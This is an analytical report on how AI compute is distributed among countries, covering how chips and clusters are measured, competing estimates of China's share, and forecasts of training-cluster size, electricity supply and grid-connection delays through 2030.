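# Unequal access to frontier AI compute by 2030 and the countries that could host large training clusters

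## What AI compute is, how it is counted and which countries have it

Artificial intelligence (AI) compute is the capacity of specialised chips to do the calculations that train and run AI models. Companies buy these chips by the hundred thousand, house them in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city, and either use them or rent them out. Most of this capacity is in the United States. China is a distant second, and all other countries together have a little under a fifth.

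Researchers broadly agree on that order but much less on the shares. Recent estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15% of the world total, and a widely copied 2025 ranking places it seventh, far behind the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and South Korea. These differences arise mostly because the estimates count different things in different units, and because the ranking counts sites that nobody has built yet.

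### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. The main families are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and, in China, Huawei's Ascend. By late 2025, the five biggest designers had together delivered about 20 million of these chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Each chip uses about a kilowatt of electricity at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022 and has since become the standard against which other chips are compared, cost $34,000 at release.

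Training is the process that produces a model. Over weeks or months, the chips process large amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's parameters. Each chip needs the intermediate results of the others, so they exchange data constantly over very fast links. A training cluster is a set of AI chips connected closely enough to train one model together. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. It uses the same kinds of chip, but a single request occupies only a small number of them, so an operator can spread the work over many sites. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly data compendium from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that the energy used to answer users can overtake the energy used for training within months of a model's release.

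A country's total number of chips is a poor guide to its capacity for training. A country with 500,000 chips spread across fifty sites has plenty of inference capacity but may not be able to train a leading model at any of them.

The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identified Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, as the leading system of March 2025, with 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power requirement of 300 megawatts (MW). Its successor, Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), draws 1,246 MW, according to Epoch AI's latest listing. From here on, a "large cluster" means a site, or a few linked sites, drawing at least one gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW), the output of a typical nuclear power plant. A "frontier cluster"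 means one close in size to the world's largest that year, so the threshold rises over time.

### H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Counting chips one by one would be misleading, since a recent chip can do several times the work of an older one. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, the conversion takes a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, divides it by the H100's, and multiplies the result by the number of chips:

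H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. "8-bit" means that the chip writes each number in eight binary digits. Using fewer digits reduces precision but increases speed, and as a rough rule halving the digits doubles the speed. The formula uses the 16-bit speed for a chip with no 8-bit mode, so that chip counts for about half of what it would if all chips were compared at 16 bits, a difference that matters for China.

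The unit is based on a chip's specified speed, but how much useful work a chip does also depends on its memory, the links between chips and the software. Inference depends especially on memory. Growth in specified speed can therefore differ greatly from growth in useful capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

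Gigawatts measure the electrical power that a site or a stock of chips can draw. Some figures cover only the chips, while others also include servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building. The AI Index puts the rated power of all AI chips at 11.8 GW at the end of 2025, and multiplies this by about 2.5 to include everything else, which gives 29.6 GW. Epoch AI describes the full draw as roughly twice that of the chips. Two reports about the same data centre can therefore differ by a factor of two or more and both be correct.

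Sites also rank differently by power than by computing capacity, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI lists Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, as drawing 1,037 MW for its computing equipment and holding 818,000 H100e. Oracle's at Abilene, Texas, draws only 824 MW but holds 1,019,000 H100e. Colossus 2 holds 1,475,000 H100e, or just under 1.2 million per gigawatt of computing equipment. That ratio is a useful conversion for present-day American sites, but it doesn't apply to older chips, Chinese chips or the chips of 2030.

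The AI Index puts the world's total stock of AI compute at 17.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. This is probably too low, because its series shows the stock growing by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 and only half a million in the fourth, which suggests that sales data for the last months of the year were incomplete. Figures that Epoch AI published in April 2026 imply a total of 20 to 22 million. Both totals are already out of date, because the stock roughly tripled during 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, but shares of the total change more slowly.

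### Host, owner and user

Every cluster has a host, the country where it stands; an owner, the company the chips belong to; and a user, whoever runs work on them. People say a country "has" compute in any of these three senses, which causes confusion.

Within the United States, a cluster's owner and its user can be different companies. When Epoch AI compiled its dataset of clusters in 2025, the plan for Abilene was that Oracle would lease the capacity to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. SpaceXAI owns the first Colossus cluster, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a rival model developer, as the cluster's user.

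The distinction matters more when the host, owner and user are in different countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), citing press investigations, reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company from Singapore, keeps tens of thousands of Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia. If a Chinese developer rented them, the chips would appear under Malaysia in a table of hosts, Singapore in a table of owners and China in a table of users, and all three tables would be correct. This is plausible because, according to Epoch AI, United States export controls as of April 2026 generally allowed Chinese customers to use chips in data centres outside China, subject to restrictions on the purpose and checks against sanctions lists.

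Hosts and owners also have different powers. A host government can inspect a site, tax it or, in the extreme case, shut it down. But hosting does not give it a trained model, or even a place in the queue for the chips, unless it has negotiated for one. The owner decides who rents the chips, and the owner answers to the government of its home country.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by first working out how many Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, mainly from reported revenue. It then divides those chips among buyers using company filings, analysts' estimates and press reports. It runs the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reports the median. Chips that a developer rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's.

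Epoch AI calculated that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies like these, which own very large cloud data centres, are called "hyperscalers". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owns about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers.

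Governments and universities have fallen far behind companies. In Pilz and colleagues' data on computing clusters, companies' share of computing performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The most expensive public machines in the data cost $600 million each, compared with $7 billion for Colossus.

The ownership figures have known weaknesses. Chip vendors book revenue when they deliver, often to a firm that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before the chips run in a data centre. Some sites have several owners, and a significant minority of chips is categorised as "Other". These problems are unlikely to change the overall pattern, but they make a difference of one or two percentage points between companies fairly meaningless.

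Companies often use AI compute that they do not own. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, own almost none of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google uses its quarter of the world's AI chips for its own research laboratory, its search and advertising products and its outside cloud customers, but does not publish the proportions. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute does not go to the top laboratories, and it now keeps a separate count of the compute that leading developers use, described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. No comparable count exists of users by country, which is a serious gap because most governments without their own cluster care about use rather than ownership.

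### Where the chips stand

For location there are two main sources, both from Epoch AI and its collaborators, and they work in quite different ways.

The newer one combines customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production to infer where chips have ended up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which lists the October 2026 results, puts the United States' share of compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. Europe may have a quarter of this, since Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI, assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of the global total, measured in gigawatts.

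Comparing the 72% with the ownership data suggests that American companies own more compute than the United States hosts. The five hyperscalers' 71% excludes SpaceXAI, which had about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, as well as CoreWeave and other American cloud firms. The two estimates cover different periods, so subtracting one from the other would not give a precise gap. But American ownership exceeding domestic hosting makes sense, because the hyperscalers also build data centres abroad.

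The older source, by Pilz and colleagues, counts clusters. They searched company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and news reports for systems with AI chips on a single campus, and kept those with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They found about 500 between 2019 and early 2025. The United States hosted around 75% of the total performance in March 2025 and China around 15%, and Epoch AI gave the same shares for May. Britain, Germany and Japan, all strong in the older kind of scientific supercomputing, had become marginal.

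A list of known clusters is useful because it shows where compute is located, but its coverage is poor. Its compilers estimate that it captures 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and it covers government machines much better than company ones. They still consider the distribution between countries broadly representative. They are less sure of the trend. China's share in the data rises from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% in early 2022 and then falls, and they cannot say whether the peak was real or caused by missing data.

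### Why China's share is 5%, 10%, 11.5% or 15%

The table sets out the competing figures.

| What is counted | Source | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that companies own, in H100e, without smuggled chips | Epoch AI | End of 2025 | 71% for five hyperscalers alone | Just over 5% |
| Chips that arrived in the country or came from its own factories | Epoch AI | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
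| Chips that companies own, in gigawatts | Europe 2031 | 2026 | No figure | 11.5% |
| Known clusters, by 16-bit speed | Epoch AI | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

The 5% figure is the narrowest. It covers chips that vendors sold openly to companies based in mainland China, plus Huawei's chips. It leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

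The same report implies that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e through legal purchases or domestic production. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to nearly 1.9 million. The world total stays at about 22 million because the ownership data already count the smuggled chips under other buyers. China's share of it rises from just over 5% to between 8% and 9%, or to about 7% at the low end of the smuggling range and 13% at the high end.

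This brings the ownership figure close to the 10% from customs records. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to smuggling. Trade data can capture some smuggled servers, because the receiving country may record a server that the sending country did not. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The customs estimate also extends into 2026. The two methods have largely separate sources of error and agree to within a couple of percentage points, which is fairly good evidence that roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute is physically in China.

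The 11.5% and the 5% come from the same ownership data. Europe 2031 attributes the gap to Chinese hardware needing more electricity for the same rated speed. The two percentages imply that a Chinese-owned H100e draws more than twice as much power as one owned elsewhere. Gigawatts are the right unit for planning an electricity grid, but they overstate how much computing Chinese developers can do, and would do so even if no chips had ever been smuggled.

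Several effects raise the 15% figure for China. Pilz and colleagues calculate national shares from 16-bit speed, but their totals in H100e are 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union, which gives China about a tenth. The share is probably lower in H100e because many of the chips in Chinese systems have no 8-bit mode and so lose half their weight in the conversion. Google also publishes very little about where it installs its TPUs, so the largest single owner of AI compute is badly under-represented, and so is the United States. The date of the data matters too, because Chinese companies' share of ownership has been falling. Finally, a list of clusters includes a machine regardless of how its chips got into the country.

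The opposite error is to treat China's 15% share as a lower bound. Staff of the US Federal Reserve (2026), who use the cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so much of China's computing infrastructure is hidden. That is surely right for the absolute amount, since the 110,000 H100e of known clusters in early 2025 are a small fraction of what China must have had. But the share could be too high or too low, because most American capacity is missing from the list as well.

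The most defensible estimate for the compute available to Chinese developers within China currently seems to be between 8% and 10%. Their total also includes compute they rent in other countries, which none of these estimates covers.

### A ranking that counts unbuilt sites

Estimates for China differ by a factor of three at most. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a 2025 ranking of countries by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, contains much larger errors. It lists 39.7 million H100e for the United States, 23.1 million for the UAE, 7.2 million for Saudi Arabia, 5.1 million for South Korea and 400,000 for China. The UAE's figure alone exceeds the AI Index's 17.1 million for the entire world, and even the higher estimate of 22 million. The ten countries in the ranking add up to about 79 million.

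TRG cites Epoch AI's dataset of 746 clusters as its source. The dataset includes both existing and planned sites and labels each accordingly. Four UAE entries, all marked "Planned", are listed at 20 million, 2.5 million, 250,000 and 55,000 H100e. They total 22.8 million, which accounts for nearly all of the UAE's score. The largest is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi due for completion in 2030.

The ranking also counts the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE three times. It adds the 250,000 H100e for that phase to 2.5 million for the whole 1 GW project and 20 million for the 5 GW campus that includes the project. Epoch AI itself calls the 20 million a very rough estimate, based on the campus's stated power and completion year. It assumes about 4 million H100e per gigawatt, more than three times the ratio at Colossus 2, because Epoch AI expects the chips of 2030 to be far more efficient. TRG could have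 noticed the problem from its own text, which lists 188,000 AI chips in the UAE. To reach the ranking's total, each chip would have to do the work of more than 120 H100s.

The same thing happened further down the list, where South Korea's 5.1 million corresponds to a single planned site of 3 GW and planned sites account for almost all of Saudi Arabia's 7.2 million. TRG in effect ranked countries by the volume of public announcements, and China drops to seventh place mainly because its companies and authorities announce so little. The Federal Reserve's staff left China out of their own chart of planned clusters for lack of information.

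Counting data centres is also an unreliable way to compare countries' AI compute. The AI Index reports 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China, but notes that these counts ignore size and computing capacity. Germany does not have more AI compute than China, despite its higher count. Most data centres store files and run websites, and one campus like Colossus 2 has more AI compute than hundreds of them combined.

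### How few countries have a large concentration

TechRepublic's *Global Divide* (2025) reported that University of Oxford researchers found data centres specialising in AI in only 32 countries, most of them in the northern hemisphere. The United States and China operated more than 90% of these facilities, and Africa and South America had very few.

Many countries have an AI data centre, but the five largest known sites, whether measured by power or by computing capacity, are all in the United States. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's listing included one foreign site, DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, which ranked fifth by power with 473 MW but was not in the top five by H100e. Meta's Prometheus has since displaced it from the power list. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 100,000 H100e.

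The fifth-largest known site by power now has 636 MW, and no known site outside the United States exceeds that. Only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle exceed one gigawatt when counting computing equipment alone. Epoch AI cautions that the buildings on such a campus may not share a network, so a site of that size is not necessarily one training cluster. The listing covers a minority of the world's chips, so an unlisted site of similar size could exist, most plausibly in China. On the public evidence of late 2026, however, the United States is the only country that hosts a gigawatt of AI computing in one place.

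## How large training clusters may be by 2030

Whether a country could host a leading training cluster in 2030 depends first on how big such a cluster will be. The largest AI site today has a little over 1 GW of computing equipment. Forecasts for 2030 run from 4 to 16 GW, and the sites now under construction point to the lower half of that range.

### The record for a single site

Epoch AI calculated the seven-month doubling time, or 3.3-fold growth a year, in June 2026 by fitting a trend to the sites that had set size records over the previous two years. Five American companies had held the record by then, and Amazon's New Carlisle site had set it three times.

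| Date | Record site | Owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
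| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's latest listing, so the fit does not include it. The fitted line gives about 1.4 million H100e for late November, so the trend has held for roughly another half-year.

The 54 months from June 2026 to the end of 2030 would bring 7.7 doublings, or about 210-fold growth. That would raise the record from 760,000 H100e to roughly 160 million, seven times the world's total AI compute at the end of 2025. The growth rate is quite uncertain. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates within their margins of error, the rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, which would mean growth of between 40-fold and 1,500-fold over four and a half years.

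The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the capacity of the largest site. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and there are hints of a further slowdown. If 2.5-fold growth continued to the end of 2030, the world's stock would rise from about 22 million H100e to about 2.1 billion. A site with 160 million H100e would then hold 7–8% of the total, compared with a little under 3% for Colossus 2 today. That is a large share for one site, but not impossible, given that Google already owns a quarter of the world's AI compute.

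Electricity is a much harder limit. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power, 160 million H100e would need about 135 GW, or 40 GW at the 4 million H100e per gigawatt that Epoch AI has assumed for 2030. A separate trend leads to the same figure. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single site, counting only computing equipment, had doubled every ten months. The record was 946 MW in June 2026 and would reach 40 GW at the end of 2030 at that pace. Epoch AI puts New York State's peak demand at around 31 GW.

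A 40 GW site would also cost about $1.3 trillion at New Carlisle's price per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle, at about 1.1 GW, cost $35 billion. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that the largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026. One 40 GW site would therefore cost nearly as much as these companies together would spend in two years at the 2026 level. The seven-month doubling will almost certainly end before 2030.

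The trend may end soon. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when new sites in Iowa and Louisiana would bring the record back to the trend. Epoch was less optimistic in its September analysis of power. Three sites should set records in the first half of 2028: Meta's Hyperion with 1,676 MW, New Carlisle with 1,925 MW and Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin with 2,263 MW. Each would have about half the power that the trend predicts for its date. A line through the expected records rises only 1.5-fold a year.

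Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown because the historical trend rests on just six records. The list for 2028 may also be incomplete. Colossus 2 went from no working chips in early September 2025 to 1.475 million H100e fourteen months later, so a company could still start a site next year that surpasses all three.

### Estimates of a leading cluster's power

In 2024, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, forecast that the largest clusters of 2030 would have about a million chips and draw around 5 GW, probably across several campuses. Pilz and colleagues extended the trends of 2019 to 2025 and projected that the largest cluster in June 2030 would draw 9 GW and have two million chips, with hardware costing $200 billion. In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, estimated that the largest single training run would draw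 4 to 16 GW.

Epoch AI and EPRI started from the computation that goes into a leading model, which has been growing four- to fivefold a year. Two things reduce the power this requires. Chips do more work per unit of electricity, and developers let training runs last longer. The relation is:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

The energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year, and Epoch AI expects training runs to lengthen by 10% to 20% a year. With 4.5-fold annual growth in compute, the power needed for a run grows by 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8-fold a year. The published range is 2.2- to 2.9-fold, and its lower end is the historical growth in power. Epoch AI did not model whether anyone could supply the electricity, and says that growth on this scale may not be feasible by 2030.

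A country with a small cluster could, in principle, train the same model by running the cluster for longer. But according to IFP, chips and algorithms improve so fast that a developer planning a run of more than about 14 months would do better to wait for better equipment. Using chips more efficiently would also help a little, because GPT-4's training used only about a third of its chips' theoretical speed. IFP calculates that longer runs and perfect efficiency together could shrink the required cluster by a factor of 11 at most, which would offset about 18 months of growth at the frontier.

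The older forecasts have held up fairly well, though for different reasons. IFP relied partly on a reported plan by Microsoft and OpenAI for a 5 GW supercomputer as early as 2028. Epoch AI now expects Microsoft's largest site that year to have less than half that capacity, but 5 GW remains a reasonable figure for 2030. IFP also warned that, on the trends of the time, a shortage of electricity in the United States would push most new AI capacity abroad. The five largest known sites are still all in the United States.

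Pilz and colleagues' forecast has been the most accurate so far. They expected power to double every year from Colossus's 300 MW in March 2025, which gives about 2.7 GW for May 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin is expected to have 2,263 MW of computing equipment, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. The largest cluster's power was above their trend in 2025 and 2026, and the expected slowdown would bring it back to the trend.

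Epoch AI's September analysis is newer than any of these but stops in May 2028. Extending it to the end of 2030 gives a rough range of 6.5 to 20 GW of computing equipment at the largest site. The low figure assumes that the record grows 1.5-fold a year after Fairwater Wisconsin, and the high figure assumes that it returns to 2.3-fold growth. Slower growth seems more likely because it requires only that companies keep building as they now plan to, while faster growth requires them to make up a shortfall that is already visible.

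Uptime Institute expects developers to build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and only half of those to reach their planned power (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026). If so, only about a quarter of the announced power will ever be in use, and estimates based on announcements alone would be too high. Epoch AI's list is stricter than a list of announcements because it includes a planned site only once construction has started.

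### Forecasts of the world total

The size of the leading cluster also depends on how much AI capacity the world builds, and forecasts of that total differ by more than a factor of three.

| Forecast | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | Average electricity use of all data centres in 2030 | 108 GW (950 TWh a year) |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | AI data-centre capacity in 2030 | More than 100 GW is plausible |
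| IFP | Growth in AI power demand by 2030 | Could exceed 130 GW |
| RAND | AI data-centre capacity in 2030 | Up to 327 GW |
| Europe 2031 | AI data-centre capacity by 2031 | About 370 GW |
| AI Futures Project | AI data-centre capacity in 2030 | 435 GW |

The figure from RAND, an American research institute, comes from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made its estimate in April 2025, and Europe 2031 uses a lowered version of it.

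IEA and Europe 2031 appear to disagree most, but part of the gap arises because they use different measures and years. IEA gives energy use of 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) over a year, which is an average of 108 GW. Europe 2031 gives capacity, the most that data centres could draw. It expects growth of about 1.25-fold in the final year, so its figure for 2030 is nearer 300 GW. Epoch AI finds that AI sites typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity, which would put the average at 180 to 240 GW.

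The difference in scope between the two forecasts works in the opposite direction, because IEA's 108 GW also includes data centres that store files or run websites. IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, while the total for all data centres rises by 465 TWh. Unless other data centres use less electricity, AI-focused ones can therefore use at most about 700 TWh in 2030, an average of 80 GW. The forecasts still differ by a factor of two to three, which converting units cannot resolve.

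IEA and Europe 2031 differ on how fast growth will slow. A tripling in five years is growth of 25% a year, but IEA's own figures show that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and its satellite tracking shows that the most advanced AI sites more than tripled their capacity in 18 months. IEA expects growth to slow because of shortages of grid connections, gas turbines, memory chips and finance. Europe 2031 expects growth to slow gradually from its current 2.2-fold a year, mainly because the number of machines that can print the most advanced chips is limited.

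The IEA's projection is probably too low for AI, since it would require growth to halve almost immediately. Europe 2031's projection is probably too high, since chips need powered buildings and not every country can provide them in time. The early evidence favours the higher forecasts. The ITU report projected about 21 GW of AI capacity in 2025, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives about 30 GW for the last quarter of that year. But 2.5-fold growth in chip capacity cannot continue until 2030 under any of these forecasts, because the resulting 2.1 billion H100e would need more than 500 GW, even with the efficient chips that Epoch AI expects.

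A leading site with 6.5 GW of computing equipment would need about 8 GW including cooling. If the world has about 300 GW of AI capacity in 2030, that would be a little under 3% of the total, about the same share as Colossus 2 has today. If the world has only 100 GW, the same site would account for 8%, and fewer companies could afford to build one.

### Training across several linked sites

A cluster of several gigawatts can be spread across several sites. The simplest way to divide a training run among them is data parallelism, in which every site keeps a full copy of the model. The operator splits each batch of training data among the sites, and each site uses its share to calculate how the model's parameters should change. These changes are called gradients and consist of one number for every parameter. The sites exchange and combine their gradients, make the same update to every copy of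 the model and move on to the next batch.

The cost of distance is the time that chips spend waiting for this exchange:

time per exchange = length of fibre × 5 microseconds per km + (number of parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ bandwidth

The first term is the time light takes to travel through the fibre, which more spending cannot reduce. The second depends on how much fibre the operator lays. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could send the gradients of a model with only about 560 million parameters in under a second. Leading models have far more parameters, so operators need dedicated lines.

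Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) describes a hypothetical 10 GW network of data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre connects the sites. The data centres would hold about 3.7 million chips and could complete a training run 100 times as large as Grok 4's, the largest up to then, in 100 days.

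The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Epoch AI estimates that putting more than about 1.1 billion tokens in each batch brings little further benefit. At that batch size, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds. Each exchange must take less than a quarter of a second to keep the lost time below 5%.

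The delay over 4,800 km is 24 milliseconds. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients total about 1,150 trillion bits, and a link of 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) per second carries them in about 190 milliseconds. The total time, just under 220 milliseconds, meets the target. In the worst case, with the chips idle during every exchange, the run takes 105 days instead of 100.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that providing this bandwidth on land would cost $410 million, with $290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches. That is little compared with the data-centre buildings, which would cost about $90 billion, and the servers, which would cost another $150 billion.

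Nobody has built such a network, and Epoch AI's plan assumes that coordination within each site is already solved. More links mean more failures, and getting permits for fibre across many jurisdictions takes time. A future training method might also require far more communication between chips, which would put a scattered cluster at a disadvantage. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to link distant ones mainly for clusters above 10 GW.

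Training across separate sites has partial precedents. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's example covers only pre-training, which is the hardest stage to split between sites. A growing part of training consists of generating practice data and letting the model attempt problems, much of which sites can do separately.

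The lack of a single gigawatt grid connection therefore does not rule out a large cluster in a country with several medium sites. Linking four 250 MW sites on a 1,000 km ring would add only 5 milliseconds of delay. The sites would train a smaller model than the one in Epoch AI's plan, so they would also need less bandwidth. If model size and training data each shrink with the square root of the available compute, a 1 GW cluster would need links of roughly 1 petabit per second. Building them would be a large project for a national telecoms company, but would cost little compared with the chips.

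To work as one cluster, the four sites would still need a single operator, or several under a common contract, with compatible chips and dedicated fibre. Four data centres that belong to rival cloud companies and serve different customers would not qualify. Linking sites adds no chips or power, and it helps the leaders at least as much as anyone else. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's Stargate programme alone to exceed 9 GW across its American sites by 2029, so a country that links four medium sites will be competing with companies that can link several very large ones.

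### Why one gigawatt, and why several

The 1 GW threshold for a large cluster applies to total power because governments and developers usually announce that figure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that total power is 1.2 times the power of the computing equipment at hyperscalers' sites and 1.4 times elsewhere. An announced gigawatt therefore leaves 700 to 830 MW for computing.

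With 2030 chips, such a cluster might hold around 4 million H100e, nearly three times as many as Colossus 2 does now. It could train any model that developers can train in 2026, and do so faster. A much lower threshold would include dozens of ordinary cloud campuses, and a much higher one would leave few sites to compare outside the United States.

A 1 GW cluster would be well behind the leaders. With the same chips, it would need 500 days (about 16 months) for a training run that a 5 GW cluster finishes in 100. If a run would take more than about 14 months, it makes more sense to wait for better equipment. A frontier cluster in 2030 therefore means several gigawatts, from about 4 GW upwards. Forecasts range too widely, from 4 to 16 GW, to support an exact figure. Fairwater Wisconsin, which should be the largest site in the world in 2028, would fall short of 4 GW in 2030 unless Microsoft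 expanded it or linked it to other sites.

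## Electricity and the time it takes to connect a site

In much of the world, getting electricity for a cluster of several gigawatts takes longer than putting up the building. According to the IEA's April report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), developers complete a data centre in one to two years, but the wait for a grid connection can reach five to ten years in many places. The industry calls the period from a project's approval until its chips are running "time to power".

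### How a site gets its power

A developer first needs land, which makes up about 1% of a data centre's capital cost, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. A 100 MW site takes up to 250 acres. Land that already has access to power costs far more, because the buyer is paying for the connection. Specialist firms often seek permits for several sites at once and sell the viable ones to the large technology companies.

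The developer then asks the local utility or grid operator for a certain number of megawatts and joins a queue. Many developers file speculative or duplicate requests, so the queues far exceed what anyone will build. In Texas, large customers were waiting for 63 GW in December 2024, about three-quarters of it for data centres. By January 2026 the queue exceeded 230 GW, while the state's record demand was 85 GW. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that developers drop two-thirds of data-centre requests once they have to pay.

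For each request, the operator's engineers study how the new load would affect the network and which lines and substations they would have to reinforce. They do the same for every request to connect a power plant, so serious projects wait behind speculative ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected waiting times reported by the IEA and local news.

| Place | Reported wait for a data centre's grid connection |
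|---|---|
| Netherlands | Up to 10 years |
| Germany | Up to 7 years |
| Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years |
| United Kingdom | 5 to 7 years |
| Kanto (the Tokyo region) | More than 5 years |
| Spain | 3 to 5 years |
| California | 3 years |
| Malaysia, Italy | Under 3 years |
| United States as a whole | 1 to 3 years |

Once approved, a site still needs large transformers, which lower the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level that customers can use. Manufacturers build each one to order. Before the pandemic, the wait in North America was one year. It now averages more than two years and can reach five. Only one American company makes the type of steel that transformers need, and it can't make enough.

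A site outside a built-up area often needs a new or stronger transmission line as well. The United States built an average of 2,000 miles of line a year from 2012 to 2016, but only 700 miles a year from 2017 to 2021. In India, a line between states typically takes 30 to 36 months, and land disputes can add years. A South Korean line from the east coast to the capital region, originally due in 2019, is eight years late.

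A data centre in the United States that depends on a new power plant could wait more than five years for electricity. New plants above 20 MW waited a median of 30 months in 2024 for approval to connect, and then took another 35 months to start operating. Texas connects plants in two to three years because its grid operator lets them connect before all network upgrades are finished and tells them to cut output when the lines are full.

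Data centres can make a similar bargain. If they reduced their demand 1% of the time, the American and European grids could take about 110 GW more data-centre capacity, according to an IEA estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. In March 2026, Google announced that it was writing 1 GW of such reductions into its utility contracts.

Some of these steps can overlap, and the slowest determines when the site is connected. The IEA estimated in 2025 that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

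### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to compare this delay with the other costs of a data centre. It covers a hypothetical 100 MW site over twelve years in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The model assumes that a hyperscaler pays for the site with its own cash and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips, which it replaces every four years. It also assumes that the chips are in use 70% of the time and rent for $10 an hour at first, then for less as newer chips come out.

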